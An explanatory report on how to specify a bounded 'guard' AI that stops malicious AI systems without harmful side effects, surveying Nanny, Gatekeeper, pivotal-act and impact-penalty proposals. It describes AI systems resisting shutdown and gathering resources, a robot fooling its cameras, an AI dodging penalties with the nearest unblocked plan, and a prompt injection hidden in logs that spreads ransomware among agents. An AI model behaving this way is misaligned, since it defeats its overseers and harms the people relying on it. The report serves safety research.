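# Specifying a protective task for a bounded AI agent without harmful side effects

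## Proposals to use one AI to stop dangerous others

In AI safety research, specifying a task means stating what an AI system should do, and what it must leave alone, precisely enough for the system to act on the statement safely. Most of the example tasks researchers use are small, such as filling a vat or painting a car, but since 2011 several writers have proposed building a single capable AI for a very large task, stopping other AI systems from causing a catastrophe. This report calls this system the guard. Its targets are malicious AI systems, meaning systems that pursue catastrophic harm, whether the aim is their own or their user's. The guard's principal is the person or body entitled to instruct it, correct it and shut it down.

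The case for a guard is that a developer who learns to make its own AI safe does not make anyone else's AI safe. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call safety methods local if they affect one AI at a time, such as alignment (giving a system the goals its makers intend) and boxing (confining it). A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth. A local method can become global if an international agreement spreads it, or if the first AI built with it becomes the world's dominant power. The guard is a version of the second route.

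In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. In his view, restraint by the leader only delays the disaster. Building a weak, harmless system does not help either, because it cannot stop a later developer from building a strong one; his example is a sponge, which is safe but stops nobody. He does not derive the two years or the five actors, but his argument requires only that several actors eventually gain this ability and that one of them is careless.

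### From the AI Nanny to the AI police

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the first of these proposals in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), reasoning from five premises. He argued that nobody can practicably halt technology, that smaller and less capable groups can do greater damage as it advances, and that people increasingly lack the means to monitor it. He also argued that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machines far smarter than people set the pace of change. His fifth premise, which he marks as a value judgement, is that permanently restraining technology is undesirable, so his Nanny has an end date.

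He gave the Nanny these components:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and physical
- control of a massive force of robots, with links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars
- an architecture with explicit goals, which picks whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them

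The goals themselves came preprogrammed:

- strong inhibitions against modifying those goals, against rapidly modifying its own intelligence, and against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance
- a mandate to hand the world over, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods
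- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals

This list is odd as a specification. Goertzel meant it as a sketch of a class of systems, so its wording should not be read too strictly, but he never tells the Nanny to stop malicious AI as such. The closest item concerns technologies that threaten the Nanny's own ability to work. That would include a new form of encryption that blocked its surveillance, but a weapon that endangered people without affecting the Nanny would be covered only if it fell under some other goal. The list also includes ending disease and scarcity, which has little to do with protection and gives an extremely powerful machine an open-ended programme on top of its protective job.

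The handover after 200 years is also not guaranteed. Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary and suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if nobody has solved the hard problems by then. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity eternally. The principal has no way to end the job early. If somebody solves the problems after 20 years, everyone still waits out the remaining 180. Goertzel offers only "Oops" as an answer to what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake.

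The physicist Max Tegmark described a guard whose task is much shorter to state in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). The "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, whose goal is to stop anyone from creating another one while interfering as little as necessary. In this scenario, slightly subhuman helper robots abound and human-machine cyborgs exist, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

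The Gatekeeper is the clearest warning in this literature about short specifications. Its mandate includes a clause against side effects (interfere as little as necessary), yet it still has a very large side effect, because the clause limits only how the Gatekeeper does its job, and the job itself blocks progress. The ban on superintelligence also has no end date, and it would apply to a superintelligence that everyone wanted as well as to a malicious one.

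In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes using narrow AI to prevent unauthorised artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad, human-level or greater ability). He thinks a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to postpone. Narrow AI systems draw their strength from large amounts of data and other resources instead of general intelligence. What he calls the core contradiction of AI safety is that AGI "must exist and non-exist simultaneously", because the world needs powerful AI to prevent global risks, but powerful AI is one of those risks. Under his proposal, an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. It then runs a worldwide surveillance system, the "AI police", which predicts what dangerous people will do and stops them before they can create an unauthorised AGI.

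Turchin presents this as a temporary measure and calls it "dangerous but realistic". Much of the danger comes before any policing starts, because his routes to the decisive advantage include a credible first-strike capability and cyberweapons planted inside an enemy's nuclear control chains. He expects such an advantage to last perhaps no more than a year. Weaker AI may be easier to control, but in this plan the power comes from the state that owns it, so the hard part is specifying that state's orders rather than the software.

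### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky proposes that the guard AI perform a single action rather than keep watch continuously. *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, the website where he and others wrote up alignment concepts, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The page illustrates this with someone dealing cards until an ace turns up. The aces represent superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable without being pivotal. By the same standard, curing cancer is not pivotal, and a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

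One candidate on Arbital's list is a limited AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only temporarily and with only acceptable collateral damage. The act is therefore finite, but it has to make a lasting change to humanity's prospects.

According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Arbital's definition of the term dates from 2015 and began to spread around 2020 and 2021, when MIRI published a series of conversations on alignment. "Pivotal" at first covered world-destroying events too, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good ones. Since then people have stretched it to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One commenter on the post accepts that use only if the delay comes with a second plan that turns those years into a lasting good outcome. That condition matters for a guard, which is mostly a way to gain time.

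Yudkowsky's standard example is "burn all GPUs" (GPUs are the chips on which AI systems train and run). He uses it, without advocating it, to indicate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to keep half a dozen other developers from ending the world six months later, and he calls it a mild overestimate. He concludes that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not perform any act of this kind. Turchin's narrow systems rather support this point, although they look like a counterexample, because they rely on the backing of a nuclear superpower.

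A second commenter rejects the whole approach, arguing that engineers make nuclear power plants safe mostly by adding layers of defence across the system, not through one heroic intervention. The reply in the same thread is that AGI is a new kind of event, so general lessons about complex systems barely apply to it. Neither side has an actual case to cite as evidence. A related essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts that humanity should change course sharply but objects to having a single agent bring about the change.

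### Why a limited task looked easier

Yudkowsky had a task-directed AI in mind for such an act. It follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope to be completed with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe.

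A bounded agent can ask its principal for clarification if it notices partway through a job that its order is ambiguous. The job is also limited in space, time and effort, so at some point it is done. Such an agent may need fewer powers, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. However, Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI* that an AI can often derive a forbidden ability from more general ones. Describing one job may also be simpler than describing everything people value. "Cure cancer without killing the patients" is difficult to spell out, but a complete account of human ethics is surely harder. Even so, Arbital suggests that the problem may only go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

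Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted even that much in the comments on the page. He argued that to carry out an order without doing harm, an AI must already predict fairly well what its user would call harm, and he saw little hope of specifying "do no harm" without such predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could follow a cruder rule of avoiding needless effects in general and reporting any large effects it expects so that a person can check them. It would then make a burrito without needing to know whether making one was truly the right thing to do.

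Yudkowsky's answer is persuasive for small jobs. It is less persuasive for a guard, because nearly everything a guard does on purpose is a large effect that somebody would have to check. Christiano's second objection, that putting a human into every medium-term decision quickly becomes impractical, is also stronger for a guard. A guard facing an attack at machine speed may have no time to ask.

### How a bounded goal leads to unbounded effort

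"Bounded" is harder to write down than it sounds. An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions by the results it expects from them. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* takes its example from the Disney cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick is the agent and Mickey is its principal. Suppose he wants the job done by 1 p.m. To give the order a form the broomstick can compute with, he writes a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is:

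U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and U = 0 otherwise.

That rule is the specification. It covers one vessel and one deadline, and no outcome can beat a score of 1. But the broomstick cannot be sure which outcome a plan will bring, so it ranks plans by expected utility: the number for each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome, all added up. With only ones and zeros to add, the expected utility of a plan π is just the probability that the cauldron ends up full:

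E[U | π] = 1 × P(full | π) + 0 × P(not full | π) = P(full | π).

This probability never reaches exactly 1. The broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or its memory corrupt. Say one more bucket lifts the probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991. The plan with the extra bucket then scores higher, a plan with further checks and further buckets scores higher again, and so on:

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

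Each plan takes more effort than the one before, and U does not penalize effort. The workshop floods as a side effect, a change the task did not require, because Mickey's rule gives no weight to the state of the floor. Accepting any plan that scores at least 0.95 would prevent the endless escalation, but a plan that floods the workshop also meets that threshold.

The same arithmetic gives an agent with almost any goal a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A second broomstick raises the probability of a full cauldron by a little. Staying on also raises it, because a broomstick that is switched off pours no more water. In the cartoon, when Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, it repairs itself and starts making others that keep pouring. Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote a statement that such a system seeks survival and resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its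 assigned task".

Goertzel knew a version of this argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro but set it aside. He read it as a mainly evolutionary claim about AIs that compete with rough equals, and his Nanny would have no equals. But the broomstick causes a flood without having any competitors. Goertzel was right that an AI has no obvious motive to swap its goals for selfish ones, but the broomstick causes the flood while pursuing the goal it was given.

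### What "just" has to mean

The standard exercise in this area is to have an AI "just paint all cars pink", meaning every car on Earth. It comes from Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the word "just", which requires the AI to paint the cars without causing harmful side effects.

The AI must first identify the right goal. If someone holds a picture of a pink car up to its webcam and says "do this", the AI receives only pixels. It might try to produce more pink pixels, or to get the programmer to show it more pictures. A comment on the page reports a small real example described by the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block had been successfully put into a slot, and then to reproduce that success. The robot placed the block where it looked to the cameras as if it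 were in the slot, though it was far away. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem.

If the AI has the right idea of a pink car, the word "just" rules out painting everything in the world pink to make sure of covering anything that might count as a car. It also rules out filling the universe with tiny pink cars, building machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted, and building a second AI that paints the cars and then does any of these things. The AI may not shoot people who stand between it and a car, run them over by accident, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. It also may not limit its impact through tricks such as freezing everything within reach so that little changes, or altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

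The AI should also take no more resources and improve itself no further than the painting requires, and it should ask before developing any new technology. It needs an abort button that stops everything it has set in motion. If someone presses the button while the AI is building microscopic machines, those machines must switch off too.

Painting cars pink is a cosmetic change that would only annoy most car owners. An AI that guards against malicious AI systems has to prevent things that would otherwise have happened, against the will of capable people and possibly of capable machines. This requires an enormous effect on the world, even though the safety requirements limit the AI to a small one. A specification for a guard has to pass four tests despite this conflict.

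The protective AI has to stop the threat. Many systems are safe only because they do nothing that matters, such as Arbital's example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

An AI that guards against dangerous AIs must leave everything else alone, including the parts of AI research, commerce and private life that slightly resemble the threat. The Gatekeeper fails to meet this requirement, even though its mandate requires minimal interference, because the specification must define what the guard protects as well as what it prevents.

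The guard AI must limit how much effort it puts into its task. The probability that no malicious AI exists anywhere on Earth never reaches 1, just as the cauldron is never certain to be full, so the guard would always have a reason to search one more data centre. Unlike Mickey's rule, a permanent guard's task has no deadline, so its specification needs another way to define how much protection is enough.

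The principal must also be able to correct the guard by stopping it at any moment, changing its orders, and calling off whatever it has already started. Goertzel's Nanny does badly here because it has an inhibition against modifying its goals, which is meant to keep it from drifting away from them. The objection is that it would then refuse to let people fix a mistake in those goals, and Goertzel replied that the problem is tough and has no perfect solution. Attackers make the problem harder, since whoever builds a malicious AI would like to switch the guard off or rewrite its orders. The guard therefore has to accept correction from its principal but resist anyone else's attempts to control it.

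## Stating the job: the threat, the permitted means and how long it lasts

An order to the guard must specify how long the job lasts, which AI systems it covers and what the guard may do to them. Duration comes first because it determines whether the guard can ever finish.

### How long the job lasts

A finite goal, such as "fill the cauldron by 1 p.m.", concerns the state of the world at one moment, while a standing goal, such as "keep the cauldron full", requires a condition to hold at every moment. Similarly, an AI can finish destroying a stockpile of chips, but it can never finish ensuring that no AI causes a catastrophe. A developer could give the guard a single act, a watch that the principal renews for fixed terms, or a permanent watch.

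Small yearly risks add up under a standing goal. Let rₜ be the chance of a catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through n years is then

P(n) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

If the guard holds the risk at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 90% chance requires a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.1%. Nobody has measured the real rate, so these numbers only illustrate how demanding the goal is.

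| Length of the watch | Survival at 1% a year | Survival at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 99% |
| 100 years | 37% | 90% |
| 200 years (the term of Goertzel's Nanny) | 13% | 82% |

If an agent must guard against a catastrophe forever, any constant yearly risk above zero makes the chance of survival approach zero over time. That chance stays above zero only if the yearly risks fall quickly enough for their sum to be finite. For example, if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, there would be about an 82% chance that the catastrophe never happens.

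This is why a maximiser with a permanent order never stops. The broomstick could not reach certainty either, but nothing it did after 1 p.m. could raise its score. Under a permanent order, more effort can always lower the risk for some future year. A threshold helps less than it did with the cauldron. A guard that has to give the world a 95% chance of surviving a century must hold the yearly risk near 0.05%, which still takes a hundred years of work. Cautious plans may also miss a threshold that drastic ones clear easily.

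The forum post *Minimum Viable Alignment* asks whether developers could aim for any future people could live with, instead of the best one, and suggests a mostly inactive AI that only prevents a superintelligence from forming. One commenter objects that even this mundane goal could lead the AI to kill all humans and take over the galaxy to make sure it succeeds. The commenter assumes that the AI seeks power, which not every design has to do. But if an AI does maximise, a standing goal gives it a reason to go that far.

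A single act may not give lasting protection. People often shorten Yudkowsky's GPU example to "melt all GPUs and then shut down", which is a finite task. The objection is that the factories, designs and engineers would survive, so people would build more chips. The order must therefore also tell the AI to keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU until people know how to build AI safely. The AI would then have to monitor the world's chip production continuously and deal with angry owners who try to stop it, and somebody must be able to end the task.

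The description of the target also has to expand beyond GPUs, because ordinary processors can do some of the same work. Chip designers could learn which features the melting machines look for and build an AI chip without them. A limit on computing power per machine would miss work split across many small computers. Yudkowsky himself says in *AGI Ruin* that an AI hunting GPUs with microscopic machines in such a complicated open environment would be needlessly difficult to align. The AI also could not learn from a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice the early ones.

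A better single act may exist. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes finding one as an open problem, and lists an end state that is exceptionally easy to pinpoint among the desired features. The page gives the example of an AI that only writes proofs of theorems. A separate program checks each proof, reports whether the theorem is proved and discards the proof. This task is clear, finite and probably safe. However, nobody has a plan for using it to prevent a catastrophe, and humanity lacks the coordination to build only proof-writing machines indefinitely.

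That leaves a watch with fixed terms. The guard's goal then has an end date, after which further effort does nothing to advance it, and people decide whether to continue the watch. Fixed terms do not improve the odds, since ten successive ten-year terms with a 1% risk of failure each year still give only a 37% chance of no failure over the whole century.

If the order covers only events before 31 December, the guard has no reason to stop an attack that someone prepares in December and launches in January. The order therefore has to cover preparation as well. The guard would also have no reason to avoid causing damage that appears after the term ends. Arbital points out that the broomstick could fill the cauldron on time and then destroy the world after 1 p.m. without breaking its order.

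Renewal also carries a political risk. Arbital warns of a continuing moral hazard, because people who can give a powerful AI new orders may be tempted to misuse it for as long as they use it. A fixed term is still the most workable choice, because a single protective act seems to turn into ongoing protection anyway, and permanent protection gives the AI a reason to control the whole future.

### Which systems count as malicious

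Developers could define the threat by what a system can do, what it does, what it is trying to do, or whether it has permission to run.

Capability is the easiest of these to check if the limit is a number, such as the computing power used in training. But such a limit would cover a powerful medical research system that harms nobody and miss a weaker system that helps a criminal group attack a power grid. The order also can't single out only the harmful capabilities. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones, and similarly, the skills for defending a network are mostly the skills for attacking it. The guard would probably exceed the limit too. An order to stop every AI that strong would apply to the guard and to its developer's next model unless it exempted them. If it did, attackers would try to obtain the exemption.

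If the order defines the threat by behaviour, it can list acts such as an AI system breaking into networks, copying itself onto other people's machines or resisting shutdown. Security testers also break into networks, with the owners' consent, so the guard needs to know when they have it. Timing is a more serious problem, because a system could behave perfectly until it is ready to do damage, or do the damage within minutes of its first suspicious act.

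"Malicious" refers to intent, which is what people care about here but is also the hardest thing for a guard to observe. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a crisis exercise in which a simulated National Security Council advised the President on a global cyberattack. In the second turn, the players learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, in RAND's words, "without known motives". A guard with a strict intent clause could do nothing at that point, although the agents were already undermining economies and militaries. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's summary of the exercise, reports that attributing the attack properly emerged as a key need for shaping an international response. An intent clause also leaves out accidents such as the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that did far more damage to the early internet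 than its maker expected.

Permission is simpler to apply because the principal, or a body it trusts, keeps the list of permitted systems. Turchin's AI police, for example, hunt for "unauthorised" AGI. The rule would cover students and small companies that never applied for a licence, but it would miss a licensed system whose developer got its goals wrong, or a stolen copy of a licensed model running under the original's name. It also moves much of the judgement from the guard to the licensing office, which is probably an improvement, but only if the office is competent and honest.

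Combining conditions helps protect harmless systems. For example, the order could cover only systems that lack a licence and are also copying themselves onto other people's machines. But each extra condition also lets some dangerous systems through.

### Teaching the threat by example

Developers may decide that no written definition is good enough and show the guard examples instead. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell a parable about how this can go wrong. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does remarkably well. Then researchers notice that the Soviet tanks were all photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network has only learned to tell bright images from dark ones. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues a similar story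 from his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

A guard would learn from recorded attacks. If most of those attacks came from rented servers at night, it might learn to look for rented servers at night.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting an AI to report what it knows, defines this ambiguity exactly. Training is ambiguous between the developers' intended goal U and another goal Ũ if, in every training situation, the best possible behaviour for U is also the best possible for Ũ. The paper shows that such training can produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues Ũ, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. It does not estimate how often this happens. It also notes that training cannot include questions too difficult for people to evaluate. A guard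 would face many of these, because people cannot correctly label an attack program they cannot understand.

One remedy is to have the AI notice when several simple concepts fit its examples and ask which one the user meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* suggests the AI could describe the candidates in words or generate new pictures that distinguish them. In the tank story, asking about a picture of an American tank on a sunny day would settle the matter. Noticing the ambiguity is the hard part, because neural networks are, according to Taylor and colleagues, notoriously overconfident. Most of the mathematical guarantees in this field also require new cases to resemble the old ones. That assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the classifier and disguise their tanks. Spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters, and the makers of malicious AI would surely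 adapt in the same way.

Another remedy is to train in situations where the intended goal and its lookalike lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does not require developers to know these situations beforehand, but it assumes that they can train in them once they are identified, and that the reward signal there reliably favours the true goal. For a guard, the most informative situation is a real attempt at catastrophe, so developers would have to use simulations and hope they are realistic enough. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has worked on extending concepts sensibly when the world changes, as physicists did with mass after special relativity. He discusses this in the AXRP podcast episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

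### Drawing the concept narrowly

Developers can also ask for a conservative concept, a simple rule that accepts as few things as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits and is more conservative, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule, but it is not simple and would never accept a new case.

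Developers may not have to think of every danger if an AI stays close to examples known to be safe. Suppose an AI is learning to make burritos from examples. If developers show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it bad, it may learn to avoid botulinum but still use ricin. If it instead stays close to burritos that people have eaten safely, it avoids both poisons, even if no one has mentioned them.

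An early attempt to put this into mathematics, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, measures how far an AI strays from what normally happens. Let b(x) be the probability that the ordinary process produces burrito x, and f(x) the probability that the AI produces it. The "bits of unnaturalness" are

u = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x).

If no burrito is more than 1,000 times as likely under the AI as it is normally, u is about 10. The useful consequence is a bound on harm. For any cost that is never negative,

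expected cost under f ≤ 2ᵘ × expected cost under b.

At 10 bits of unnaturalness, the AI's burritos are on average at most about 1,000 times as harmful as ordinary ones. This limit is reassuring if ordinary burritos are almost harmless, but less so if each has a tiny chance of changing history for the worse, which the post acknowledges is possible. Chance benefits normally balance such harms, but an AI needs only one bit of unnaturalness to discard the half of the burritos with good consequences.

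The measure has other faults. Every new way of making burritos produces some that the old ways almost never would, so a strict limit could leave the AI unable to make anything. Several burritos can also be more dangerous together than each is alone, because together they might spell out a harmful message. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Armstrong (2017) tried to build a case in which an AI lowers its unnaturalness score by filling burritos with microscopic machines that filter out some of the carbon atoms. Jessica Taylor objected that burritos full of machines should count as very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but replied that the learned distribution also allows for burritos with metal in them. The exchange leaves open whether his example works, but it shows how much the measure depends on what the AI counts as ordinary.

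The burrito example is also a misleading guide to malicious AI. An AI making burritos can stay within a narrow concept because it chooses which burrito to make, but an attacker chooses what a malicious system looks like and will choose something outside that concept. One comment on Arbital's page proposes a training formula that weights a false positive 100 times as heavily as a false negative. That might be sensible for deciding which systems the guard may destroy, but it would be reckless for deciding which ones it should mention to a human. The guard needs a broad concept of the threat for reporting and a much narrower one for forceful action.

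### What a 1% error rate does

The rarity of the threat makes this distinction more urgent. Suppose the guard watches 10,000 computing sites and 10 of them host malicious systems. Its test detects 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

Only about one alarm in eleven is correct. A guard that shut down every site it flagged would close about 100 harmless sites to stop 10 malicious ones. To make nine alarms in ten correct, it could raise only about 1.1 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. If only one site in the 10,000 were malicious, the rate would have to be about ten times lower again.

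Adding a second test is easier than making the first one nearly perfect. If the guard tests each flagged site again, with the same accuracy and independent errors, about 9.8 true alarms and 1.0 false alarm remain, which meets the target of nine in ten. But the errors of two tests are rarely independent. If the first test mistakes a hospital's backup software for an AI copying itself, the second probably will too, and an attacker who has learned to pass one test may well pass both.

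False alarms add up over time. A guard that raises one a day raises about 365 in a year, although many of them may concern the same few unusual sites.

### What the guard may do

An order can either forbid or permit certain actions. Forbidding actions tends to fail as the AI becomes more capable, though it is the natural way to write an order.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why, using the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise a list of drugs. It then looks for a drug not on the list. When they penalise giving people any drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and finally to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty removes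 one plan but not the goal that made it attractive, so the AI settles on the closest plan that avoids the penalty.

A guard could behave the same way. If its order forbids cutting the power to a data centre, it might persuade the electricity company to do it. If the order also forbids persuasion, it might set off the fire alarm.

The argument assumes that the AI chooses actions for their results, that the domain is too complicated for people to list every similar plan, and that people lack a full definition of what they value, which they could otherwise write into the goal. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a programmer can ban the centre square completely, because there are only eight others to check. Christiano replied on the page that building an AI to maximise something and then excluding bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and he expected reasonable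 developers to avoid the whole approach. He and Yudkowsky barely disagree about the danger, but they do disagree about whether developers will build systems of this kind. A guard is a likely candidate, since its developers want it to get results against clever opponents.

Arbital therefore favours approved actions over a list of bans. Current security practice already does something similar on a small scale. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for AI agents, describes a company in which some agents read system logs while others repair faults. An attacker hides an instruction in a log file. One agent follows it and passes it on to the others, and the maintenance agents spread ransomware. The framework's controls include read-only access to logs, limited permission to write files, a list of allowed commands, and human review of critical tasks. This is a design example, so it does not show how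 well the controls hold up against determined attackers. The scenario still applies directly to a guard, because a guard would regularly read material written by attackers.

A list of approved actions can still allow a result nobody approved, because permitted steps can add up to one. Conservative planning partly addresses this by having the AI prefer plans that resemble ones people have approved before. Asked for a burrito, it buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building the burrito atom by atom. If an unusual step is better, the AI flags it and asks. However, Arbital warns that a powerful AI could search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative" just as it would in any other rule. Familiar plans are also less useful for guarding than for cooking, since some attacks will be new.

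Permitted actions differ greatly in how much harm they do if the guard is wrong, so the order should arrange them in steps:

- Report: tell the principal about a suspicious site and change nothing.
- Ask: request permission for a named action, with the evidence for and against it.
- Isolate: cut the site's outside connections for a limited time, leaving its machines and data intact.
- Disable: stop the system and, if necessary, destroy it.

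Given the error rates above, the agent can reasonably report all 110 or so alarms from the first test. It should wait for the second test before isolating anything, and a person should approve every decision to disable.

It may seem better to let the guard weigh the costs for itself. Suppose wrongly disabling a site does harm C, and leaving a malicious system running does harm L. If p is the probability that the site is malicious, disabling it has the lower expected cost when

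p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L).

Let L be 1,000 times C, which is modest for a catastrophe. The threshold is then 1/1,001, just under 0.1%. After the first test, a flagged site has about a 9% chance of being malicious and a site that passed has about a 0.001% chance. The guard should therefore disable all 110 or so flagged sites, about 100 of them innocent, and leave the rest alone. But if L is a million times C, the threshold drops to about 0.0001%, and even the sites that passed exceed it, so by this arithmetic the guard should disable all 10,000 sites. Cost-benefit reasoning will justify almost any amount of collateral damage if the catastrophe is given enough weight. The order therefore needs a fixed limit on how many sites the guard may act against, regardless of the calculation.

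Measures that reach beyond a single site can be much blunter. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, considers high-altitude nuclear explosions that disable electronics, an internet shutdown, and specialised "hunter/killer" AI. The explosions would damage critical infrastructure and risk nuclear escalation. An internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not fully work, because the network has so many redundant routes. A hunter/killer AI, which is close to what a guard would be, is more targeted, but Vermeer considers it speculative and warns that it could introduce new risks. A guard's order should rule out the first two measures entirely and leave any decision about them to governments.

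### A sample specification

The following order is for a one-year guard over the 10,000 sites. The right-hand column gives the main gap in each clause.

| Clause | Wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Watch the sites on the attached register. | Nobody watches a malicious system on unregistered machines. |
| Term | Work from 1 January to 31 December, counting preparation for later attacks. Then stop, unless the principal renews the order. | A late renewal leaves the sites unguarded. |
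| Threat | Look for any AI system that lacks a licence or exceeds it, and that copies itself without consent, resists shutdown or prepares an attack on essential services. | A licensed system can behave well until it is ready to attack. |
| Enough | Inspect each site daily. Stop inspecting once the estimated chance of a malicious system there is below 1 in 10,000. | The estimate is the guard's own. Across 10,000 sites, the clause also tolerates up to one malicious system on average. |
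| Means | Read logs, run approved scans, contact the principal and isolate sites. Do nothing else, and do not build or direct other AI systems. | Permitted steps can combine into a result nobody approved. |
| Steps | Report every alarm. Isolate a site for at most 24 hours after two positive tests. Disable a system only if the principal approves that case. | The principal may answer too late, or rely on evidence that the guard selected. |
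| Limit | Isolate no more than five sites at once, and never a hospital, power station or emergency service. | Attackers can use six sites, or hide in a hospital. |
| Side effects | Cause no other significant change for the sites, their owners or the people who depend on them. | "Significant" has no measure, and stopping an attack is itself a significant change. |
| Correction | Obey the principal's order to stop, change course or reverse an action at any time. | An attacker with stolen credentials can look like the principal. |

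On the first day, the first test produces about 110 alarms, and the second reduces them to about 11, of which 10 are correct. The guard may isolate five sites. The other six stay connected while officials read the reports, and about five of those are malicious. Raising the limit to 11 would cover all the sites that day, but the attackers could then set off alarms at 11 innocent sites and use up the new limit before attacking.

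## Measuring side effects and penalising them

The sample order tells the guard to cause no other "significant" change, but it gives no way to measure significance. Researchers have mostly approached this problem with a subtraction. The agent earns a reward for its task, which is a number it tries to make as large as possible, and it loses points for how much it changes the world:

total score = task reward − weight × amount of change.

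An impact measure is a formula for how much an agent changes the world. Researchers hope that "large effect" is simpler to define than "bad effect". Any list of bad effects has gaps, as the AI with the heroin plan showed. A measure of change could cover harms that nobody thought of, because most disasters involve large changes, but it has the drawback of covering good changes too.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe two cases that a penalty has to distinguish. An agent crossing a room can save time by walking through a vase, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would prevent both. A penalty can be weighed against what the agent gains from each action. Suppose the penalty for breaking something is 5 points, the shortcut is worth 1 and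 the omelette is worth 50. The agent then walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs. A penalty of 60 points would stop it making the omelette, and a penalty of half a point wouldn't stop it breaking the vase, so the developer has to get the size of the penalty roughly right.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the rule as

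U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the weight of the penalty. They recommend capping u at a level the AI can approach without much difficulty and leaving R uncapped, so that no success at the task can outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

To calculate R, the AI compares the world in which it is switched on (event X) with the world in which it stays off (¬X). The comparison makes sense only if there is a real chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sending the switch-on signal down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

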